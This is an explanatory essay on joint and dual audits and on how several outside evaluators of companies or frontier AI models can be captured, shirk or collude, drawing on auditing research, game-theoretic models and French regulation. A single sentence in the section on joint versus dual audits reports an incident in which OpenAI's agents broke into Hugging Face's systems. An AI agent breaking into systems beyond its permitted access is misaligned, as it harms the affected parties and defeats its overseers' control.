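# Joint audits and multiple independent evaluators as a safeguard against capture

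## What a second evaluator is supposed to add

In a joint audit, two or more firms audit one company's accounts and sign a single shared opinion. France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966, and *Joint Audit*, a briefing from the International Federation of Accountants, reports that they occur in up to 55 jurisdictions. One reason for having two firms is that management then has to win over two auditors instead of one. Similarly, developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now let several outside organisations test their models or review their safety claims, and some people want governments to require this. How much protection a second evaluator gives depends heavily on how the arrangement is set up, and some arrangements make a favourable verdict easier to get.

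### Who pays the auditor

A statutory audit is a legally required outside examination of a company's annual accounts. Every company in the United Kingdom needs one each financial year unless it is exempt, according to the *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. The auditor reports to the shareholders, who also vote on the appointment. At listed companies and other public interest entities, however, the board's audit committee runs the selection and agrees the fee, and the company pays. The 350 largest listed companies paid their auditors about £1 billion in 2017. The CMA considered audit committees only a partial solution to the problem that companies select their own auditors.

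American law also requires listed companies to hire an outside auditor at their own expense. The company being audited therefore hires, pays and can dismiss its auditor, while the people who rely on the audit opinion do not. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, treats this as a main source of the auditing profession's problems.

Outside evaluation of frontier models rests mostly on private agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who take part voluntarily, under individually negotiated contracts, and who keep much of the leverage over the terms. Payment arrangements vary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, states in its *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for the work, though companies give it model access and usage credits. Anthropic, which develops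 Claude, pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already had a joint business group.

### Capture without a bribe

Capture means that an evaluator's judgement comes to serve the party it evaluates, through money, access, career prospects or familiarity. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most compromised auditors do not know they are compromised, a process they call moral seduction. They argue that outright collusion is the exception, though it does occur. American regulators found that the audit firm Arthur Andersen had conspired with Waste Management to hide accurate accounting data from the public.

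Capture starts with ordinary incentives. A client is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large audit firm may survive losing any one client, but the loss may hurt the partner in charge of the account. Auditors at all levels take jobs with the companies they audit, and those who hope to do so have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Audit firms also sell other services to audit clients. By 1999, non-audit work brought the major American firms 66 percent of their revenue and 70 percent of their profit.

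These incentives bias judgement. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically, and experiments find the same bias in professional auditors. The auditor's task makes this worse, because auditors approve or reject accounts that management has drawn up, and people are more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to write one themselves.

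The bias can also reinforce itself. Moore and colleagues sketch a four-year sequence. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would mean having to explain last year's decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation in the hope that the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are hiding what they did in earlier years. No one takes a bribe, and the auditor never faces a plain choice between honesty and corruption.

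Moore and colleagues offer the sequence as a hypothesis about how cases like Enron came about, and the field evidence for the wider theory is mixed. Some studies find that large consulting fees biased auditors' judgement, and others dispute it. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors harms audit quality. The laboratory evidence on self-serving bias is stronger than the evidence on how often it distorts real audits.

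An AI evaluator's need for access can compromise its independence, as an auditor's need for fees can. An organisation that wants to test a developer's next model needs that developer's cooperation, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead assessors to soften or omit critical conclusions. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets criteria that rule out holding equity in the developer or depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator whose whole programme needs early access to a handful of companies' models will struggle to meet the operational criterion.

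A second evaluator might help in several ways. The client has to win over two organisations, an evaluator who did not approve last year's borderline practice has no earlier decision to defend, and each evaluator has to justify its work to a peer. The accountability research that Moore and colleagues review suggests that people reason more self-critically when they answer to an expert audience whose views they cannot guess in advance, and an independent second auditor is close to such an audience. The French audit regulator, H3C, also claims in *Joint Audit in France* (2022) that two auditors are less likely than one to become too familiar with management. However, none of this addresses the first cause on the list. If the same managers choose, pay and can replace both evaluators, both work under the same incentive.

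Another argument for two evaluators is unrelated to capture. Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, report that supporters of joint audits most often argue that two heads are better than one, since two pieces of evidence give more precise information than one. This is true of honest mistakes, because averaging two equally noisy measurements with unrelated errors halves the variance of the error, but averaging does not reduce a bias that both evaluators share.

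### Joint or dual, overlapping or divided

Arrangements with two evaluators can differ in how the evaluators report (joint or dual audits) and in what each one examines (overlapping or divided scopes).

In a joint audit, two or more firms audit the same accounts and sign one opinion. The two auditors of a listed group, for example, plan the work together, split the fieldwork and review each other's files before signing. AI testing has few true equivalents. The nearest is an incident investigation in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked alongside each other to document how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

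In a dual audit, two firms each do the whole audit and report separately. For example, a company's board and its main lender might each commission a complete audit of the same year's accounts, or two laboratories might each run a full set of safety tests on an AI model and publish their own reports. Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013) use different terms in their research review, *Joint Audit*. They call work done twice in full a "double audit" and use "dual audit" only when two auditors give separate opinions on different sets of financial information.

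Two evaluators have overlapping scopes when they answer the same question about the same object, which means one can catch the other's failure. Examples are two auditors who each value the same portfolio of bank loans, and two laboratories that each test whether the same model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

When evaluators divide the scope, each answers a different question or covers a different part, so each part still gets only one check. In accounting, one version of this is the shared audit. *Shared and joint audits*, from ICAEW (the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales), explains that one firm audits the group accounts and usually some of the subsidiaries or divisions, while other firms audit the rest. In AI, Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators tend to specialise, with Apollo Research mainly testing for deception and SecureBio assessing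 biological risks. If Apollo Research misses a sign of deception, a biosecurity test is unlikely to pick it up.

A joint audit mixes the two kinds of scope. The auditors divide the fieldwork, and then each reviews the other's procedures, evidence and conclusions. H3C is explicit that the work is not done twice, so the auditors' work overlaps almost only in the planning and the cross-review. A thorough cross-review brings a joint audit some way towards two checks on everything. If each firm merely initials the other's file, only one firm has checked each part of the fieldwork, even though both sign the audit.

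The developers' own account of outside testing blurs a similar distinction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three functions for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own evaluation, testing the same safety claim by other methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. In the first two, the assessor's work usefully overlaps with the developer's, but catching the assessor's own failure requires another outsider working on the same question. The Forum adds that confidence grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. This supports giving assessors overlapping scope, provided they are independent.

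### An example in numbers

Suppose each evaluator has a probability p = 0.2 of being captured. Suppose also that a captured evaluator always reports favourably and an uncaptured one always finds a serious flaw if there is one. A single evaluator then lets a flawed set of accounts or a flawed model through with probability 0.2.

If a second evaluator examines the same thing and either evaluator can stop it by objecting, the flaw gets through only if the client has captured both. If the two captures are independent, the probability of this is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, a fifth of the probability with one evaluator.

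Independence is a strong assumption for two organisations with the same client. Let ρ be the correlation between the two captures, which runs from 0 for independent events to 1 for events that always come together. For two events with the same probability p, the probability of both is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.5 this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so the second evaluator helps half as much as it would under independence. Once the client has captured one evaluator, the chance that it has also captured the other is 0.6 at this correlation, compared with 0.2 under independence. At ρ = 1 the formula gives 0.2, and the second evaluator adds a fee but no protection.

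The calculation changes if the evaluators divide the work. If each takes one half, the chance that at least one half goes to a captured evaluator is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For anyone who needs every part to be sound, that is worse than the 0.2 chance of capture with a single evaluator. But the chance that a flaw in one particular half falls to a captured evaluator is still 0.2. Dividing the work therefore makes total capture rarer and partial capture more common, without changing the protection against any given flaw. It may still be worth doing for the sake of expertise, since no single organisation knows both virology and network security.

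### The rule for using the verdicts

The figure of 0.04 depends on the rule that either evaluator can stop the release or refuse the accounts. This rule also makes false alarms more common. If each evaluator wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound cases, and these errors are independent, then two evaluators raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent of sound cases, and four do so in 18.5 percent. A developer or finance director facing these delays will press for a less strict rule, and not necessarily in bad faith.

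A softer rule would require both evaluators to object before anything stops, which cuts false alarms to 0.25 percent. But the client then needs to capture only one of the two, and the chance of that is 0.36. A client who may commission two reports and publish only the favourable one is in the same position, whatever the official rule says. This is a form of opinion shopping, in which the evaluated party chooses or keeps the evaluator whose verdict suits it, or publishes only that evaluator's report.

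| Evaluators and rule | Flawed case gets through, captures independent | Flawed case gets through, correlation 0.5 | Sound case stopped by false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Two, either objection blocks | 0.04 | 0.12 | 9.75% |
| Two, both must object, or client publishes the report it prefers | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.25% |

Correlation between the evaluators has opposite effects in the last two rows. Similarity is a weakness when either evaluator can block, but when the client can shop between evaluators, it gains most from ones who differ because they give it more to choose from.

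Under the shopping rule, hiring more evaluators makes it more likely that a client with a flawed product will have a favourable report to show. The probability is 0.2 with one evaluator, 0.36 with two, and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59 with four. Four is a realistic number, since Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. The 0.59 would apply to such a group only if all four answered the same question and the developer could withhold the reports it disliked.

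A favourable report is weaker evidence when the developer chose which report to publish. Suppose a reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be flawed or sound. One favourable report from the only evaluator lowers the probability of a flaw to about 17 percent. Two favourable reports from independent evaluators, with nothing held back, lower it to about 4 percent. But if the developer chose the report from a set of four, the probability is still about 37 percent. The published report may be identical in the first and last cases. Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes do not disclose who their evaluators are, and recommend standard contract terms partly to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

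The figures of 0.2 and 0.5 are illustrative, not estimates from real audits or model tests. The example treats capture as all or nothing, whereas moral seduction works by degrees. It also assumes perfect detection. If an uncaptured evaluator finds a flaw only 70 percent of the time, one evaluator lets 44 percent of flaws through and two independent ones 19 percent, so a second evaluator also helps catch flaws that an uncaptured one misses. Most important, the example treats each evaluator's chance of capture and its diligence as fixed. An evaluator that knows a colleague is checking the same thing may do less work, and two firms that compete for one client's favour may each become easier to capture.

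### Three questions for any arrangement

A second organisation adds a check on the first one's work only if it examined the same claim about the same accounts or the same version of the model, closely enough to have noticed the first one's mistake. When five evaluators are listed, each may have examined a different question, so each question was checked only once.

Evaluators are usually required to be independent of the client, but the correlation in the formula depends on whether they are independent of each other. A 1993 French report cited by Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found that the two joint auditors belonged to the same network at about 20 percent of the country's 100 largest companies. AI evaluation draws on a small pool of full-time specialists, which Brundage and colleagues estimate is probably a few hundred people, so evaluators are likely to share methods and employers even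 without any formal tie.

When evaluators disagree, an objection may block the release, trigger a further review, be published beside the favourable verdict, or go unpublished. French joint auditors who cannot agree must set out their differing opinions in the audit report. Where no such rule exists, the evaluated party usually decides which verdict the public sees.

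## Why a second evaluator can weaken the check

The numerical example assumed that adding a second evaluator doesn't change how diligent each evaluator is or how likely each is to be captured. Economists have modelled what happens when diligence and the chance of capture do change, and found that a second evaluator can either weaken or strengthen the check. Two firms that share the blame for a missed error may each do less work, but two monitors who can expose each other may be much harder to bribe than one. Evaluators can also miss the same things even if they all work hard and take no bribes.

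### Pairing a large audit firm with a small one

Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye describe *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* as the first theoretical study of joint audits. In their model, each audit firm chooses how precise its evidence will be, for example about the value of an asset. More precise evidence costs more to produce, but it lowers the costs auditors can expect from misstatements through lawsuits and lost reputation. Big firms pay less than small ones for an extra unit of precision and bear a larger proportion of the misstatement costs.

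Each audit firm adds precision until the next unit would cost it more than it saves. In a joint audit, part of that saving goes to the other firm, so each has a reason to free-ride by doing less and expecting its partner to do the work.

A simplified version shows how the choice of partner matters. Suppose misstatements would cost the auditors 200 on average if they did no work, and each unit of precision lowers that cost by 12. A big firm spends q²/2 to produce q units, so its marginal cost is q. If it works alone and bears all the misstatement costs, it produces 12 units. If two big firms split the misstatement costs equally, each saves 6 per unit and produces 6 units. If a big firm works with a small one whose marginal cost is 2q and who bears a third of the misstatement costs, the big firm saves 8 per unit and produces 8 units, while the small firm saves 4 per unit and produces 2.

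| Auditors | Total precision | Cost of the work | Expected misstatement costs | Fee that covers both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 12 | 72 | 56 | 128 |
| Two big firms | 6 + 6 = 12 | 36 | 56 | 92 |
| One big, one small | 8 + 2 = 10 | 36 | 80 | 116 |

The figures are illustrative, but they follow the pattern that Deng and colleagues derive. Two big firms produce the same precision as one, for a lower fee. A big and a small firm together produce less precision than the big firm would alone. If the gap in technology is small and the big firm bears a large proportion of the misstatement costs, their fee is also lower than the big firm's alone. Otherwise, the client may pay a higher fee for less precision. If the small firm in the example had five times the big firm's marginal cost and bore five twelfths of the misstatement costs, precision would fall to 8 and the fee would rise to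 131.

The small firm weakens the check because it takes on part of the big firm's liability but little of its work. Two big firms also have weaker incentives than one, but neither has to do the last and most expensive units of work. In the simplified version, these effects cancel exactly because costs rise with the square of precision. Two big firms would produce more precision than one if costs rose more steeply than that, and less if they rose less steeply.

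The fee comparison also assumes that working together has no fixed cost. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that coordination costs could make two big firms more expensive than one, and they discuss this as a reason why few companies choose joint audits voluntarily. The result about mixed pairs was relevant to a rule the European Commission was considering, which would have required large companies to hire at least one auditor from outside the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the largest audit networks), partly to let smaller firms into the market. According to the model, such a rule could damage audit quality. French companies use pairs of both kinds, so researchers have been able to test this prediction.

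### Where free-riding comes from

The underlying problem is more general than auditing. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers people who produce something together but can't observe one another's effort. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) describes the problem as finding a pay scheme that makes members work when they can see only the team's total output.

If a team divides exactly what it produces among its members, no division gives all of them an incentive to work the efficient amount. A member with a share s of the output works until s times the value of a little more effort equals the burden of that effort. The member therefore works the efficient amount only if s = 1. Because the shares add up to 1, at most one member can have that incentive.

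Suppose two evaluators sign a joint verdict on an AI model and split any damages equally if the verdict proves wrong. Each could do one more day of testing, which would cost 6 and lower the expected damages by 10. Neither does, because the evaluator who spends the 6 would save only 5. A single evaluator who bore all the damages would do both days, spending 12 to save 20. Sharing the work doesn't make it cheaper in this example, so there is no saving to offset the weaker incentive, whereas there was one for the two big audit firms.

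A penalty larger than the harm would fix this. If each evaluator had to pay the full damages, each would save 10 by working an extra day, and both would do the work. Together they would pay twice the damages, so someone outside the team would have to keep the surplus. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that such schemes produce efficient effort from people who are indifferent to risk, but not generally from people who dislike it. He proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when the result is bad. With two audit firms, it is hard to imagine a regulator punishing one and sparing the other without knowing which had done its job.

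Separate reports offer a more practical remedy. In the 1981 working paper of the same title, Holmstrom shows that comparing agents with each other helps only because it reveals information, and that competition has no value in itself. Two evaluators who examine the same thing and report separately allow this comparison. If one finds a serious flaw and the other does not, the second has to explain why it missed the flaw. A single shared opinion hides the difference from outsiders, so free-riding should be a bigger problem in joint audits than in dual ones. When evaluators divide the scope, each knows that no one else is covering its part, but comparing their reports reveals little about who worked hard.

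### How one monitor can deter another

These models cover effort but not bribery. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) study shareholders who use auditors to check on a manager with private information. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and are assumed never to collude. The model therefore cannot show whether a second corruptible auditor would help.

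In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model, a manager who faces a penalty of 100 will pay an auditor up to 100 to stay silent. Harsher penalties therefore raise the cost of keeping the auditor honest, and Kofman and Lawarrée find that maximum deterrence is not the best policy. By the same logic, heavy fines for releasing an unsafe AI model would make a favourable evaluation more valuable to the developer.

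Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, replace the incorruptible auditor with two corruptible ones and ask whether they can police each other. Suppose the manager can keep 100 if the owner believes a false report. With one auditor, the manager can offer up to 100 to support the false report, so the owner would have to pay the auditor 100 for the truth and would recover nothing.

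With two auditors, the manager has to bribe both, so he can offer each of them at most 50. The owner pays no bonus when the reports agree. When they differ, the honest auditor has evidence to prove its case and receives a reward, while the other suffers a punishment. With the reward and the punishment both set at 60, one auditor's payoffs are:

| | The other auditor tells the truth | The other auditor lies |
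|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Lie for a bribe of 50 | −10 | 50 |

Telling the truth pays each auditor better whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both lied. Collusion breaks down if the reward exceeds the bribe and the punishment is at least as large as the bribe. The owner does not have to pay the reward, because both auditors tell the truth.

Kofman and Lawarrée suggest that such a powerful scheme is rare because two auditors cost too much. They then consider sending a second auditor only some of the time, which can also prevent collusion, provided that the second auditor sometimes learns that it is second and the manager does not know whether it has. A second auditor that knows the first has lied can collect the reward for exposing the first, so it demands a larger bribe than the manager can profitably pay after the first bribe. The scheme fails if both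 auditors always know whether they are first or second, or if they never know.

### Dividing what each regulator knows

The 1996 scheme works because both auditors know the same facts, so either can expose the other. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) also finds that using several monitors helps prevent collusion, but in its model they divide the work. The regulators put their own interests first and may collude with the company they regulate. Splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring among them leaves each with less discretion, and competition between them makes collusion cheaper to prevent.

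Kofman and Lawarrée summarise an argument from an earlier paper by Laffont and Martimort that the gains from collusion rise more than proportionally with the information a monitor holds. Suppose a company has two secrets, and hiding only one is worth 20 to it while hiding both is worth 60. A regulator who knows both secrets can charge up to 60 for silence, so the government must pay that much to keep the regulator honest.

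Now each secret goes to a different regulator. Silence about one secret is worth 40 to the company if the other also stays hidden, but only 20 if the other comes out. A regulator who does not know whether the other secret will stay hidden, and wants an offer that the company will always accept, can ask for only 20. The government can therefore keep both regulators honest for 20 each, or 40 in total.

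The saving depends on the regulators making only collusive offers that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances. Laffont and Martimort derive their result under this assumption. In the example, a regulator willing to risk a refusal could ask for 40, and the advantage of separation might disappear.

Dividing the scope may also make capture less likely, a benefit the earlier probability example left out, because each evaluator can sell silence about fewer flaws. A specialist who tests only for biological risk, for instance, cannot sell silence about a cybersecurity flaw. But dividing the scope does not help catch a specialist's honest mistakes.

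### Monitors who talk to each other

Both mechanisms assume that the monitors do not collude with each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two auditors who could make a reliable agreement would both lie and keep 50 each. In the example with two secrets, regulators who pooled their knowledge could act as one and ask for 60. Kofman and Lawarrée say that the owner must prevent the auditors from communicating, and consider this realistic when the owner can choose from a large pool of auditors. They add that collusion becomes more likely when the same game repeats.

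Joint audits meet these conditions poorly, since the two firms have to cooperate and usually return the following year. Frontier AI evaluation has no large pool of evaluators. Dual audits, in which the firms have no contact until both reports are final, come closer to meeting the conditions. However, keeping evaluators apart stops them from correcting each other's mistakes before they report.

These models also assume that an owner or government sets the rewards and punishments, whereas listed companies pay their own auditors and AI developers decide which evaluators get access. No one offers an auditor more for exposing the other auditor than it could earn by keeping the client happy. The models therefore don't show that a second evaluator helps when the client controls both contracts.

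The 1996 scheme also needs evidence that can prove one auditor right and the other wrong. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* distinguishes hard information, such as experimental results, from soft information, such as a subjective assessment. A test in which a model produces working attack code is fairly hard evidence if other people can repeat it. A judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate is soft, and two honest evaluators can disagree about it. Punishing whoever is in the minority would then teach evaluators to guess what their colleagues will say.

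A further difficulty is that these auditors know when they are lying. They compare a bribe with a reward and choose the larger. If Moore and colleagues are right that most compromised auditors sincerely believe their favourable judgements, a reward for exposing false reports will not change their minds. A less biased second auditor could still catch the error, but the threat of exposure would do little to prevent it.

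### Programs that fail together

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a test of whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. They studied N-version programming, in which several people write the same program independently and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The technique had appealed to designers of safety-critical systems because, if failures are independent, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand fail together on only one in a million.

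For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

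Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. One of the Irvine programs failed only 97 times, and on 94 of those inputs a particular Virginia program failed too. The Virginia program would have been nearly useless as a check on the Irvine program, even though it failed on just 0.23 percent of all inputs.

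About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Attending the same university did not explain this pattern, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. The students seem to have made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

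The experiment used students and one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not generalize. They reject the assumption that versions fail independently, but not the technique itself, which might still reach a required level of reliability with more versions. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of the same program now that language models write code cheaply.

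The factor of ten does not apply to auditors or AI evaluators, because it could be that large only when single failures were very rare. At the 20 percent rate of the earlier example, even perfect correlation would make joint failures only five times as common as if failures were independent. The cause of the correlation probably does apply. The students made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, even though they had no client to please. Paid evaluators also face hard problems, and they share a client.

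Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways several components could fail together and change the designs accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make the components diverse. An organisation choosing a second evaluator could do the same by asking what the first one's method is likely to miss.

### When extra guards reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) sets out the three mechanisms in Sagan's argument and simulates them.

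Common-mode error is a fault in one component that brings down the whole system. More engines on an aircraft make it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the plane. Similarly, every new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers. Social shirking is when guards become less alert because they expect others to act. Overcompensation is when people take greater risks because they feel protected.

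*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) describes Sagan's illustration of shirking, in which a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards fail independently, a second guard still raises the share of attacks stopped from 75 to 84 percent, even though each guard is now only 60 percent effective. A third guard adds nothing, a fourth brings the total back to about 76 percent, and with six guards the protection is zero. For the second guard to add nothing, individual effectiveness would have to fall to 50 percent.

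Bunn's result depends heavily on how much each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness. If the reduction is 15 percent of the current value, rather than 15 percentage points, total protection rises to about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. If it is only 5 percent, protection climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there. No public data existed to show which assumption was right. Extra people can also make each person more effective, for example by allowing a rule that two people must always be present for critical tasks.

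In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, infiltration made adding guards backfire, and shirking made the damage worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire. The simulation assumes that the organisation's capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. The simulation shows how the mechanism could work, but not how often it does.

The insider problem applies to only part of an evaluator's work. A corrupt guard can open a gate for attackers, but a captured evaluator cannot approve a model alone if the other evaluator can still block it. The problem does apply to confidential access, because every organisation that can enter a developer's systems or read its files is another possible source of a leak, however honest the others are. The problem of shirking applies more directly because evaluators, unlike aircraft engines, can decide how hard to work.

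*Who's Watching?* reports an experiment in which 47 senior auditors and partners from a Big Four firm judged whether a company could stay in business. Some worked under a joint audit, some under internal review and some with no review. Those in the joint audit were the least sceptical, which counts against the hope that having to answer to a second firm makes auditors more critical. However, the experiment was small and covered one type of judgement at one firm. It also found no difference in how the groups reached their judgements, so it does not show that free-riding was the cause.

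Bunn recommends using mock attacks on nuclear sites to measure how guard forces of different sizes perform, with people from outside the guard force designing the exercises. A regulator could test evaluators in a similar way by planting known errors in practice accounts, or known flaws in an AI model, and comparing how many one evaluator finds with how many two find when working together and when working separately.

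## France: how two firms audit one company

France deals with free-riding mainly through regulation. Its rules limit how unevenly the two audit firms may divide the work and require each firm to inspect the other's files. Most of these rules came decades after the requirement to hire two auditors.

### From the 1966 law to the current rule

H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, the regulator's summary of a 2022 study by Jemaa, Jeppesen and Mhirsi, traces French joint audits to financial scandals in the 1930s. A law of 24 July 1966 made them compulsory for companies that raised money from the public, now called listed companies. According to H3C, the law responded to serious deficiencies in audits and corporate governance, and aimed partly to make auditors more independent.

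In 1984 France extended the duty to companies that must prepare consolidated accounts, which present a parent company and its subsidiaries as one business. Since 2003 it has also covered banks, finance companies, investment firms and political parties, though H3C's *Le co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022) notes that these need a second auditor only above certain thresholds. The law requires at least two auditors, and a few organisations appoint more.

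For a long time, French law barely regulated who the second auditor could be or what work they had to do. France did not ban the appointment of two auditors from the same firm until 1993. The professional standard on sharing the work, known as NEP 100, dates from 2007.

The duty for companies with consolidated accounts was in Article L. 823-2 of the Commercial Code until the end of 2023, when an ordinance of 6 December moved the code's auditing articles to new numbers in the L. 821 series. Légifrance's *Code de commerce, Article L823-10* (2023) records the change for the article that defines an auditor's task. H3C became the Haute autorité de l'audit (H2A) on 1 January 2024. In July 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that NEP 100 also binds the auditors of companies that appoint two voluntarily.

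### Choosing two separate firms

Shareholders appoint each auditor, normally for six financial years. At listed companies and other public interest entities, the audit committee first makes a recommendation after a tender, unless the company is small enough to be exempt. H2A's *Foire aux questions (FAQ) sur l'application des dispositions encadrant le contrôle légal* (2026) confirms that appointing a second auditor also requires a tender. Audit firms bid at the company's invitation, so the company largely decides who can compete.

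The two auditors may not share directors, have financial ties or belong to the same network. H2A's *Vademecum Commission des sanctions* (2026), a digest of disciplinary rulings, shows that the regulator reads this ban broadly. In 2023 it held that an indirect tie is enough for a breach, such as one person owning part of both audit firms through other companies. The regulator does not have to show that the tie influenced anyone's judgement, because such influence affects only how serious the breach is. The ban removes the most obvious reason for two auditors to fail together, but they still share a client and work to the same professional standards.

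Before accepting the engagement, each firm checks that it has the staff and skills for it. The firms then agree on the division of work and fees in consultation with the client's management and board. They record the agreement in an engagement letter, which the client must approve. According to H3C's *Foire aux questions sur l'exercice du co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022), the client must also approve any major change during the term.

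### Planning and dividing the work

Working separately, each auditor first studies the business, assesses the risk of serious errors in the accounts, and sets a materiality threshold, the size above which an error could change a reader's judgement. The two auditors then compare their assessments and agree on a plan for what to test.

The auditors divide most of the testing between them. The division must be balanced in hours of work and in the experience and qualifications of the teams, according to *NEP-100. Audit des comptes réalisé par plusieurs commissaires aux comptes* (2023), the current version of the standard published by the national auditors' body, the CNCC.

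H3C's *Avis 2012-01* (2012) added fees as a measure and set numerical thresholds. H3C issued it after financial regulators and some auditors reported questionable arrangements and its own inspectors found others.

| Larger firm's share of hours or fees | H3C's view when there are two auditors |
|---|---|
| Up to 60% | Presumed balanced, unless other facts show otherwise |
| Over 60%, up to 70% | No presumption, but the auditors need to explain the difference |
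| Over 70%, under 90% | Presumed unbalanced, and the firms should soon correct it even if they can justify it |
| 90% or more | Always unbalanced |

Even an equal split can be unbalanced if one team is much less experienced. H3C also rejects some common excuses for an unequal split, such as the client wanting a single point of contact, or one firm lacking staff or knowledge of the client's industry. But a firm may take on more work if it has unusual expertise, such as in valuing pension obligations.

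The firms also have to exchange parts of the work regularly. H3C considers this essential, since otherwise each firm would always audit the same half and only read about the other. However, it lets the auditors decide how often to exchange work.

The thresholds do not prevent one firm from doing most of the audit work across a corporate group, because they apply to each legal entity separately. Hours that a firm spends auditing a subsidiary do not count toward its share of the audit of the parent's consolidated accounts. Suppose a group's audits take 10,000 hours, with 2,000 at the parent and 8,000 at subsidiaries that need only one auditor each. If the two firms split the parent's work 60/40 and the firm with the 60% share also audits every subsidiary, it does 9,200 of the 10,000 hours, yet the split at the parent still counts as balanced.

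H3C recognises that one firm can dominate a group in this way. It lets the auditors respond by giving more of the parent's audit work either to the other firm, which strengthens the second check, or to the dominant firm, which knows the group better. The dominant firm may not take over all the parent's audit work on the subsidiaries.

### Reading the other firm's files

In the cross-review, each auditor decides whether the other did the agreed work, collected enough evidence and drew sensible conclusions from it. The reviewer doesn't have to repeat the tests, but if the evidence is unconvincing, the reviewer must discuss the problem with the other auditor and make sure that someone does the extra work.

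The regulator, H3C, clarified in its 2022 guidance that reviewing the other firm's work means reading files. An auditor cannot rely on regular conversations and closing meetings with management instead, even if it knows the client well and gets on with a competent colleague at the other firm. The reviewer must record which documents it examined, what it discussed with the other firm and what further work it thought necessary, and must finish the review before the auditors submit their report.

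Disciplinary rulings have made these requirements stricter. H2A treats a review as not done if the audit file contains no record of it. In 2025 it found questionnaires and worksheets insufficient because they showed neither critical analysis nor what the other auditor had tested. In 2024 it ruled that an auditor cannot excuse a poor review by saying that its colleague refused access to the files, since professional secrecy does not apply between joint auditors.

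In a speech on the work of H2A's sanctions committee, Daubigney (2026) described a recent decision against auditors who had reworked their files after learning of an investigation, in particular to complete the cross-review or another quality review. The committee held that the files had lost all value as evidence, but its decision was not yet final.

Inspections are the other means of enforcement. According to H3C, joint audits had been an inspection priority for 15 years, and inspectors checked the planning, the balance of work and the records of the cross-review. H2A's *Rapport annuel 2025* gives a total of 767 inspections of all kinds that year, 47 of them at firms that audit public interest entities. The profession's own body carried out 686 of the other inspections for H2A.

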